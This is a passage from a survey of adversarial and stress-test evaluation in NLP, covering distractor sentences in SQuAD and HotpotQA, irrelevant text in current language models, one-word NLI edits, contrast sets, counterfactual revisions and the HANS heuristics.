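| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | not tested | not tested |

AddAny reduced the four systems to an average F1 of 6.7. To check that AddSent didn't work only on the systems they had developed it on, Jia and Liang ran it on twelve more. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the best system scored 46.6. A system's original score was a poor guide to its adversarial score. The BiDAF ensemble beat Dynamic Chunk Reader by nearly 11 points on the original questions but scored 3.6 points below it under AddSent.

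People lost 13 points under AddSent, but much of that loss comes from AddSent keeping the worst result from up to five versions of a question. If five groups of workers each made careless mistakes on a random 3% of questions, about 14% of questions would get a wrong answer from at least one group, even without a distractor. AddOneSent shows only one version, so its figures are fairer. Under AddOneSent, people lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems lost nearly 29, averaging 46.6.

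The added sentences also almost never contradicted the correct answer. Jia and Liang read 100 examples on which AddSent had made the BiDAF ensemble fail and found one contradiction, which arose because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They found none in 100 AddAny examples, where the added words are mostly gibberish.

### Insensitivity to changed meaning

When AddSent turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, which again suggests that most of their mistakes were unrelated to the added sentence. Some of the models' errors were crude. For example, one model was asked how Kenya curbs corruption, with "Tanzania is curbing corruption" added to the end of the passage, and it answered "corruption".

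The questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly after the attack also suggest that it relied on word matching. Of these, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Such a match could offset the added sentence's similarity to the question. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes, compared with 11.8% of the failures. AddSent may change only one word of a question, which still leaves a long question with many words in common with the added sentence but can make the sentence irrelevant to a short one.

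Jia and Liang contrast this weakness with the one behind adversarial images. Image classifiers are oversensitive, because an attacker can change their answers by adding noise too faint for a person to see. The reading systems had the opposite fault, which Jia and Liang call overstability. A model may treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as interchangeable, although they report different events.

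Word matching explains the AddSent results better than those of the two word searches, AddAny and AddCommon. AddCommon doesn't draw on the question's words but still lowered every system's score by more than 20 points, so word matching can't be the whole explanation. The transfer results also suggest that AddSent exploited a weakness the systems shared, whereas AddAny exploited many quirks of individual models. AddSent examples chosen to fool one of the four systems held the other three to between 31.6 and 40.3 F1, lower than AddOneSent did. AddAny examples severely hurt the system they targeted but usually left the others between 45 and 61 F1.

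Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019), in *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, added sentences that combined the question with the right answer, which should help systems a great deal if they simply choose the sentence most like the question. They used Jia and Liang's code to help write the sentences and appended them to passages in RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from school English exams. Five systems that had scored between 41.8% and 44.1% gained at most 1.6 points. Even replacing the entire passage with the added sentence raised their scores only to between 46% and 56%. The result shows that a question-like sentence doesn't automatically determine a model's answer. It is little evidence of how the same designs read SQuAD, because these systems were weak on RACE to begin with (random guessing gets 25%) and Parikh and colleagues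 had adapted most of them from SQuAD.

Later systems can do well on AddSent itself. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) included AddSent examples in the training of ELECTRA-base, a pretrained encoder. The model reached 89.9% exact match on AddSent, close to its 90.7% on SQuAD. But when Jia and Liang had earlier retrained BiDAF on similar sentences, the benefit mostly vanished once they moved the distractor and changed the fake answers.

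### Distractors in multi-hop questions

Multi-hop questions are meant to require facts from more than one text, but a system can sometimes answer them by matching words in just one. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions written to need two Wikipedia articles each. In its standard setting, a system gets ten paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight that share words with the question. One question asks what title Kasper Schmeichel's father won in a 1992 vote by IFFHS, a football statistics body. The system is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then find his title, World's Best Goalkeeper. But only one paragraph mentions anyone winning an IFFHS vote that year, so the system can find the title without identifying the father.

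Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions in which one fact leads to the next. Their remedy, AddDoc, copies the paragraph that contains the answer. It then replaces the answer with something similar, such as "World's Best Defender", and replaces the name that links the two paragraphs with the title of a random article. The fake paragraph fits the second half of the question but has no connection with Kasper Schmeichel's father, so the original answer is still correct. They found no contradictions in a sample of 50 altered examples.

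They also took care not to create a new shortcut. A random title would normally appear nowhere else among the ten paragraphs, so a model trained on such examples could learn to skip any paragraph whose title the others don't mention. For each fake paragraph, they added a real one that mentions the same title. All the additions replaced existing distractors, keeping the total at ten.

A strong attention-based reader fell from 42.3% exact match to 26.7% when AddDoc added four fake paragraphs for each one containing the answer. In 96.3% of the cases where the reader went from right to wrong, its new answer included text from an added paragraph. The drop would probably have been larger if AddDoc had altered every question, but Jiang and Bansal did not alter questions that compare two things, about a fifth of the set, because they rarely have this shortcut.

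The same reader lost only 9 points when it was also trained to mark the sentences that supported its answer. The shortcut therefore came partly from the training objective. When only the final answer is scored, a system can get full credit without identifying the father.

AddDoc did not lower the scores of the early chat models tested in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024). The F1 of two sizes of Llama 2 and of Mixtral, none of them fine-tuned on HotpotQA, stayed the same or rose by about a point. AddDoc tests for only one way of avoiding the two reasoning steps, so these models may not have been following both. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore built distractors that offer a complete but wrong chain of reasoning that leads to an answer.

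One question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs. The first says the team held its playoff games in Maple Leaf Arena, and the second says that arena holds 4,500 spectators. Both paragraphs can be true without affecting the answer, and people in a user study had no difficulty with examples of this kind. Adding such paragraphs lowered GPT-3.5's F1 score from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama 2 70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points when four fake paragraphs were added.

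The language models also seem to have failed differently from older systems. Every language model did better when the fake paragraphs matched only the second half of the question, much as in AddDoc, than when they matched both halves. Longformer, an encoder fine-tuned on HotpotQA, showed the opposite pattern. These results are consistent with Longformer mostly matching words and the language models following a chain of facts but missing the detail that ruled it out.

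### Irrelevant and misleading text in current models

Meaningless text now has little effect on the strongest models' average scores, but the averages hide changes on individual questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before questions from four benchmarks, mostly of exam-style knowledge and reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark.

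They ran each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without, then measured the drop in accuracy on the tenth of questions where it fell most, subtracting an estimate of the drop expected by chance. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, GPT-5.5 lost 10.0 points in this worst tenth. GPT-5.4 lost 26.2, although its overall accuracy fell by only 2.1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points in the worst tenth and 3.0 overall. Gains on other questions masked most of the damage in the overall scores.

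The random letters affected different questions in different models. The correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro averaged zero, whereas AddSent's sentences had misled one system after another. AddSent's sentences also resembled the question, which random letters do not. The effect therefore looks more like the oversensitivity of image classifiers than like overstability.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traced part of such interference in older open-weight models to about ten attention heads, the components that carry information from one word position to another. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's score for "Berlin", even though its internal information about Germany remains intact. Preventing those heads from reading the irrelevant text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy.

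Text written to mislead can lower a model's score far more than random text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces *NoisyBench*, a benchmark that gives reasoning models either a random document or a passage that a language model has generated from the question to distract them. The table gives scores on MuSiQue, a multi-hop question set, and on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

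| Model | Test | No distractor | Random document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

Gemini's 50-point loss on MuSiQue is the most striking figure here, and MuSiQue is the task closest to Jia and Liang's. How much of that loss reflects a weakness in the model depends on whether the generated passages ever contradict the real ones. Lee and colleagues describe filtering out distractors that might help with a problem, which is a different check from the one Jia and Liang's crowd workers made. Their headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, also needs some care because it is the relative fall in an 8-billion-parameter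 model's harmonic mean over eleven scores, and a harmonic mean approaches zero when any single score does.

For mathematics problems, a program can guarantee that a distractor does not change the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated networks of related quantities, such as the numbers of shops on different campuses, and marked the ones needed for the answer. Statements about the other quantities are irrelevant, and the researchers can add as many as they like. On five-step problems, going from one irrelevant statement to fifteen reduced the share of solutions with every intermediate equation correct from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The models' accuracy on final answers fell less.

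More reasoning can help or hurt, and the effect seems to depend on the type of distractor. In Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's tests with random letters, even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced GPT-5.4's losses, though higher settings didn't eliminate them. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, got the opposite result with a simple question. They told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, inserted up to five statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

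DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already likely to fail, and the decline didn't appear when Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves. They also found no harm from longer reasoning on GSM-IC, an older set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that a model may try to use the numbers in a probability puzzle but has nothing to reason about in random letters.

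The newest attacks train a model to write the misleading text. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter model both to write misleading hints for mathematics problems and to solve the problems with those hints attached. The reward for a hint was the solver's success rate without it minus the rate with it, so a hint that cut success from 90% to 40% received a reward of 0.5. The resulting hints also lowered the accuracy of leading closed-source GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points.

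## Editing existing examples

Jia and Liang added text to the passage without changing its existing words. A tester can also edit the words already in an example, and then has to decide whether the correct answer should stay the same.

If an edit keeps the right answer, as a spelling mistake normally does, a model that changes its answer has reacted to something irrelevant. Such an edit can't expose a model that ignores the text, because that model's answer won't change. Edits that change the right answer can, because a model that keeps its old answer has missed something relevant. Small edits of this kind leave most surface cues in place, so a shortcut that relies on those cues gets at most one of the two versions right, as with the paired Winograd schemas.

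Some edits don't fit this division neatly. AddSent's distractors didn't change the correct answer but exposed models' insensitivity to changed words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns, an edit that fits neither group because many of the resulting items no longer have a right answer.

### Changing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Changing "very sad" to "very unhappy" gave an entailment. Changing "wine" to "champagne" gave a neutral pair, since the wine in the premise may not be champagne.

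The replacement words came from websites for learners of English, and all of them appear in SNLI's training data, so unknown vocabulary can't explain a failure. A program swapped in synonyms and more general terms to get entailments, and antonyms or mutually exclusive terms (two colours, two countries) to get contradictions. To avoid errors such as changing Michael Jordan to Michael Syria, it discarded sentences in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that was rare in Wikipedia.

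Three crowd workers then answered yes or no to whether the sentences in each pair describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds information, and whether it is incorrect or ungrammatical. If any worker answered yes to the third question, the pair was removed. Otherwise, the majority's answers to the first two determined the label. Different events meant contradiction, the same event with nothing new meant entailment, and the same event with something new meant neutral. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the resulting 8,193 pairs at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

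They tested two of the attention-based models that Gururangan and colleagues had used, DAM and ESIM, along with Nie and Bansal's stacked encoder, which turns each sentence into a vector before comparing the two. For comparison they added KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, and a rule that looks up the two differing words in WordNet and ignores the rest of the sentence. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on SNLI, with a selection of the word categories.

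| Test pairs | DAM | ESIM | Stacked encoder | WordNet rule | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 84.7 | 87.9 | 86.0 | not tested | 88.6 |
| All new pairs | 51.9 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 85.8 | 83.5 |
| Colours (red, blue) | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Antonyms (loves, dislikes) | 41.6 | 70.4 | 58.2 | 95.5 | 86.5 |
| Cardinals (five, seven) | 53.5 | 75.5 | 53.1 | 98.6 | 93.4 |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 100.0 | 70.8 |
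| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 40.7 | 56.6 |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 31.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 70.5 | 92.1 |

The overall scores can mislead because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A system that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than every system in the table. Glockner and colleagues advise against using the set as a main test of NLI.

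The results by category are more informative. The three models without WordNet all beat the WordNet rule on synonyms, but probably without having learned the synonyms. The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, which biases a model towards predicting entailment. The same bias would explain why the models treated "fifth" and "16th" as compatible. They did well on colours, which are common in photo captions, and badly on planets, which are not.

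ESIM's accuracy on a pair of words rose with the number of training contradictions that had one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. It was 40.2% with none, 70.6% with one to four, and over 91% with five or more. ESIM could therefore learn that a particular pair of words conflicts, but it needed training examples of that pair, and it generalised poorly from one pair of countries to another. Adding MultiNLI to the training data raised its overall score to 74.9%. Access to a dictionary didn't always help. KIM got 5% on planets, where the WordNet rule got everything right, though there are only 60 such pairs.

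### Stress tests for inference

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, chose what to test by sorting 200 of the stacked encoder's errors by likely cause, 100 from each half of MultiNLI's development set. In the matched half, 29% of the errors involved word overlap: the model predicted entailment when the sentences shared many words, or neutral when they shared few. In another 13%, a word such as "no" or "not" had led it to predict contradiction. Antonyms accounted for 5%, numbers for 4%, long premises for 3%, and bad grammar or spelling for 3%.

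These six causes cover 57% of the errors, and each became a test. Naik and colleagues left out errors that depended on world knowledge (12%), because a program can't easily generate examples of them. They also left out pairs that were ambiguous even to people (6%). They found no cause for the remaining 26%.

For the antonym test, a program picked an adjective or noun in a development-set sentence, selected the word's likely meaning, and replaced it with an antonym from WordNet. The original sentence became the premise, the altered one became the hypothesis, and the label was always contradiction. This procedure fails fairly often, for example when the word is part of a metaphor. At least two of three annotators agreed with the label for 86 of 100 sampled pairs.

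MultiNLI contains few quantities, so the number test uses sentences from algebra problems. In one premise, Tim has 350 pounds of cement. To make an entailment, the program changes the number and puts "less than" or "more than" in front of it, as in "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement." To make a contradiction, it either changes the number alone or adds "less than" or "more than" to the unchanged number. To make a neutral pair, it swaps the premise and hypothesis of an entailment, because someone with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. Annotators agreed with the labels for 91% of a sample and judged 98% of the sample trivial for people.

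The tests for word overlap, negation and length keep the original label by adding a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible situation. Write p for the premise, h for the hypothesis, T for the tautology and ∧ for "and". Then

p ∧ T = p and h ∧ T = h

because joining a statement to something that is always true doesn't change the situations in which the whole is true. Entailment means that h is true in every situation where p is, and contradiction means that h is true in none of them. Both depend only on those situations, so adding T to either sentence leaves the label as it was.

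The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers its overlap with the premise. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times. The additions sound unnatural, and readers might look for a hidden point in them. Annotators still agreed with the original label on 91% of sampled word overlap pairs and 85% of length pairs, similar to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI.

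The spelling test misspells one random word in the hypothesis by swapping two neighbouring letters ("teh" for "the") or replacing a letter with the one beside it on the keyboard.

Naik and colleagues ran the tests on six systems that encode the two sentences separately. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) repeated them with three pretrained encoders in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. All nine systems were trained on MultiNLI. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on the matched version of each test, or on the only version in the case of the number test.

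| System | Unedited | Antonyms | Numbers | Overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked encoder | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
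| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |

The older systems failed the antonym and number tests much as ESIM failed on ordinals. They wrongly predicted entailment when two sentences were nearly identical, and this mistake made up about 86% of the four strongest systems' antonym errors. On the number test, all six systems scored below the 33% expected from guessing.

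Most of the loss on the negation test seems to come from adding unfamiliar words at all, rather than from negation. If "not" had triggered a learned association with contradiction, the models should have made more false predictions of contradiction, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The extra errors were false predictions of neutral, as on the overlap test, where false neutrals rose from 33% to 85% of the gated-attention encoder's errors. The phrases added in the two tests differ mainly in "false" and "not", and the negation scores are only 3 to 11 points below the overlap scores.

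Pretraining nearly removed the effect of a long premise and greatly reduced the antonym errors. It helped much less when the tautology was in the hypothesis, where adding "and true is true" once still lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 26 points. BERT's errors were mostly entailments labeled neutral, while RoBERTa's were mostly neutral pairs labeled entailment. When Aspillaga and colleagues added more copies of the phrase to the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy recovered almost completely. A gap in reading ability would be unlikely to disappear when the phrase was repeated five times, so a more plausible explanation is that the models had never seen such sentences and reacted to them unpredictably. When Naik and colleagues retrained a BiLSTM on one tautology, it still failed on another.

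### Contrast sets

Rules can alter thousands of examples, but mostly in crude ways. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, usually the dataset's creators, edit test examples by hand. The experts made small changes to passages and questions, usually ones that changed the right answer.

A simple example comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people typed into a search engine. According to the passage, the White House has been the residence of every US president since John Adams in 1800. The original question is whether the president lives there, and the edited one is whether George Washington did. A model that only connects presidents with the White House will answer yes to both, although the correct answer to the edited question is no.

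Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set C(x) around a test example x as a sample of nearby examples:

C(x) ⊂ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here x′ is an edited example, y′ is its correct answer, d measures the distance between two examples and ε is a small limit. No formula for d can identify which changes to a text are small but meaningful, so the experts used their judgement. A model's consistency is the percentage of sets in which it answers every example correctly, including the original.

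The experts wrote their edits without checking whether a model failed on them. Gardner and colleagues worried that this check would bias the set towards one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

They covered ten datasets, five of which test reading. Besides BoolQ, these are DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage), Quoref (working out whom a pronoun refers to), ROPES (applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation) and MC-TACO (judging how long or how often things happen). DROP and Quoref are scored by F1, ROPES and MC-TACO by exact match, and BoolQ by accuracy.

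| Dataset | Edited examples | Model | Original test | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 947 | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | 700 | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | 974 | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | 339 | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Team members who hadn't written the edits tried samples from two of these datasets. They scored 3 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals for ROPES (73.0 vs. 76.0) and 7 points lower for Quoref (88.4 vs. 95.2), while the models scored about 15 points lower on each. The edited examples are therefore somewhat harder, at least on Quoref, but not enough to explain the models' losses.

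In the original DROP data, questions about which event came first tend to follow the order of the passage. The model scored 47.3 F1 when the experts changed the order of events, compared with 67.5 when they made questions more complex by adding a reasoning step. The lower score on reordered events suggests that the model had relied on the regularity in the original data.

Low consistency can be hard to interpret because it may only reflect low accuracy. On MC-TACO, the model gets 38% of the originals and 14% of the edits right, so its consistency can't exceed 14%. If its successes on the two sets were unrelated, it would get both right about 5% of the time (0.38 × 0.14). The 8.0% in the table is slightly above that, and it is low because the model is inaccurate. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) makes the same point with a more careful calculation, in which this model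 is more consistent than 95.2% of equally accurate ones.

Another of Gardner and colleagues' tasks shows the opposite pattern. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded", but if it is changed to "with local US commanders", it belongs to "talks". A parser attached 64.7% of such phrases correctly in the original sentences and 46.0% in the edited ones. Its consistency, the share of cases where it got both versions right, was 17.3%, compared with the roughly 30% expected if the errors were unrelated. For certain word sequences, the parser favored one attachment and seldom changed it when the end of the phrase changed.

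Expert editing does not guarantee correct labels. For another BoolQ passage, about the film *The Fate of the Furious*, the edited question asks whether this film is the first of multiple movies. The published answer is yes, although the passage mentions the ninth and tenth films in the series as still to come. Gardner and colleagues also stress that contrast sets can reveal a model's faults but cannot show that it has none. A model that passes may still fail on a nearby example that nobody wrote.

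In 2020, some researchers thought it would be difficult to automate edits that change an example's answer, because a program that could make them reliably would have to be able to do the task. Language models can now do the task to a degree. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes the only correct one, leaving the options unchanged. Edits by models aren't always small, though. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) gives an example in which the premise describes a choir singing in a church, and the neutral hypothesis "The church has cracks in the ceiling" becomes "The church is completely empty and silent". The label changes to contradiction, but the edit also replaces every word after "The church", along with any cues in those words that it should have held constant.

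### Revising pairs to fit a new label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers edit examples to fit a specified label. The examples included 2,500 pairs from SNLI, with equal numbers of each label. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels and kept the premise fixed. In a separate task, they rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis. The general instructions were to make the new label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

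In one premise, an older man with glasses raises his eyebrows. The original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. One worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which is an entailment, and another revision, "The man wears bifocals", is neutral. An edit to a premise can be equally small. The hypothesis "He is fishing" is neutral if the premise is that a man is standing on a river bank, but a contradiction if he is standing there with only a camera.

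Three other workers then voted on whether each new label was right, and Kaushik and colleagues settled any split votes themselves. They kept an original only if all four of its revisions passed, which removed about 9% of the data. The final set has 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing. Some labels are still debatable. For example, a woman "cutting something with scissors" is using a tool, but the set labels a woman "reading something about scissors" as contradicting the claim that she is using a tool, when neutral seems at least as good a label.

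A hypothesis-only model's accuracy on pairs with revised premises follows almost directly from its accuracy on the original pairs. Each hypothesis appears with three premises and three different labels, but the model predicts the same label each time because it doesn't see the premise. A prediction that is right for the original pair is therefore wrong for both revised pairs, while one that is wrong for the original is right for exactly one of them. A hypothesis-only BiLSTM trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the originals and 15.4% on the revised premises, close to the expected (100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5%.

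Revised hypotheses are a weaker test of this shortcut. The same model scored 53.2% on them, well above the 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. Workers who write a new hypothesis evidently still use some of the words that give away the label.

A BERT model that saw both sentences scored 90.4% on the originals, 74.3% on revised hypotheses and 54.3% on revised premises. It clearly used the premise, or its accuracy on revised premises would have been close to 15%, but it still got nearly half the examples wrong when only the premise changed. Kaushik and colleagues intended the pairs mainly as training data, and these results don't show whether training on them helps.

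*DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, later used the revised pairs to test prompting. It placed the edited version of each test pair in the prompt as a solved example. The paper reports that this example improved GPT-3.5's accuracy and left GPT-4's about the same, although a model that copied the example's label would have been wrong.

### Families of variants for current models

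Current models answer most simple questions correctly, so a single edit seldom reveals much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often a model answers every prompt in a family of closely related prompts correctly. Each family has an original and three variants that require the same kind of reasoning, though the answer may differ. In one family, every prompt shows words with coloured letters. The original asks for the colour of the second letter of each word, and the variants ask about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant.

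Kelly and colleagues selected the prompts adversarially. A prompt could start a family only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Each variant had to produce a failure in a panel of seven models, the original five plus two newer ones. This left 315 families. They then gave each original to four people and dropped the family if fewer than three solved it. After a further check for ambiguous or wrong answers, they had 136 families of four, or 544 prompts. Because the prompts were chosen for producing failures, the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests. However, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the prompts were finished, so the set isn't simply a record of those models' past failures.

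Each model tried each prompt six times. If c of the six tries were correct, the chance that four tries drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five correct tries out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product over its four prompts, so it is the chance that all sixteen drawn tries succeed. A single slip in 24 tries cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

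The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single tries right. On the sixteen-try measure, they scored from 80.5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra), averaging 85.8%.

That drop looks large, but independent errors would have produced a much larger one. The five models averaged 96.9% on single tries. If every try had the same chance of success and failures were unrelated, the chance of sixteen successes would be

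0.969¹⁶ ≈ 0.60

The actual average was 26 points higher, so the errors must be concentrated. They could be concentrated in certain families, which would suggest that a model lacks a particular skill, or in certain prompts. The scores for single prompts help to tell these apart. On average, the five models had a 95.5% chance of getting four tries at one prompt all correct. If the prompts in a family then failed independently of each other, the family score would be

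0.955⁴ ≈ 0.83

This is close to the observed 85.8%. A model that fails a prompt is likely to fail it again, but is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the variants, so most failures depend on something about the individual prompt. Often, many models fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed tries. The other three prompts accounted for 11 combined.

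The models compare better with people than the benchmark's name suggests. People solved 90.8% of the originals in one attempt, which is lower than the best models' rate on the full set, and Kelly and colleagues attributed all the misses to human error. Nobody tested people on sixteen tries. Someone who was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all sixteen right about 85% of the time.

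Of the 18 models' wrong answers, 73% were errors in perceiving an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and had little to do with reading. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 57 text-only families, and between 64% and 89% on the 79 with images. Extra reasoning helped much more with symbols than with images. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

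A smaller group of errors, 8% of the total, is closer to what Glockner and Gardner tested. In these, the model accepted a false assumption in the question or answered a familiar version of the question instead. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after the prompt had changed the condition that the solution depends on.

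## Sentences built from templates to test a heuristic

Building every sentence from a template gives a tester more control than editing existing examples, because the template fixes the grammar and the correct label and only the vocabulary varies. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used templates to test their suspicion that models trained on MultiNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This heuristic gives the wrong label for half of the pairs in their dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

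### The three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues broke their suspicion down into three heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each one predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis meets a condition.

| Heuristic | Condition on the hypothesis | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All its words are in the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
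| Subsequence | It is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | It is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." → "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

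In the sentence about the senator, "the lawyer danced" is a run of neighbouring words but not a complete unit, because "near the lawyer" belongs with "the senator". Every complete unit is also a run of neighbouring words, and every such run contains only words from the premise. The constituent heuristic is therefore a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap.

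McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these heuristics for two reasons. One was the way some models represent sentences. A model that ignores word order, for example, can use little besides which words the two sentences share. The other was the MultiNLI training set, where they counted the pairs that meet each condition.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that support it |
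|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row includes the rows below it, so subtracting the subsequence row from the lexical overlap row leaves the pairs in which the hypothesis reorders the premise's words or skips some of them. Of these pairs, 884 support the heuristic and 189 contradict it, so the heuristic is still right for 82% of them.

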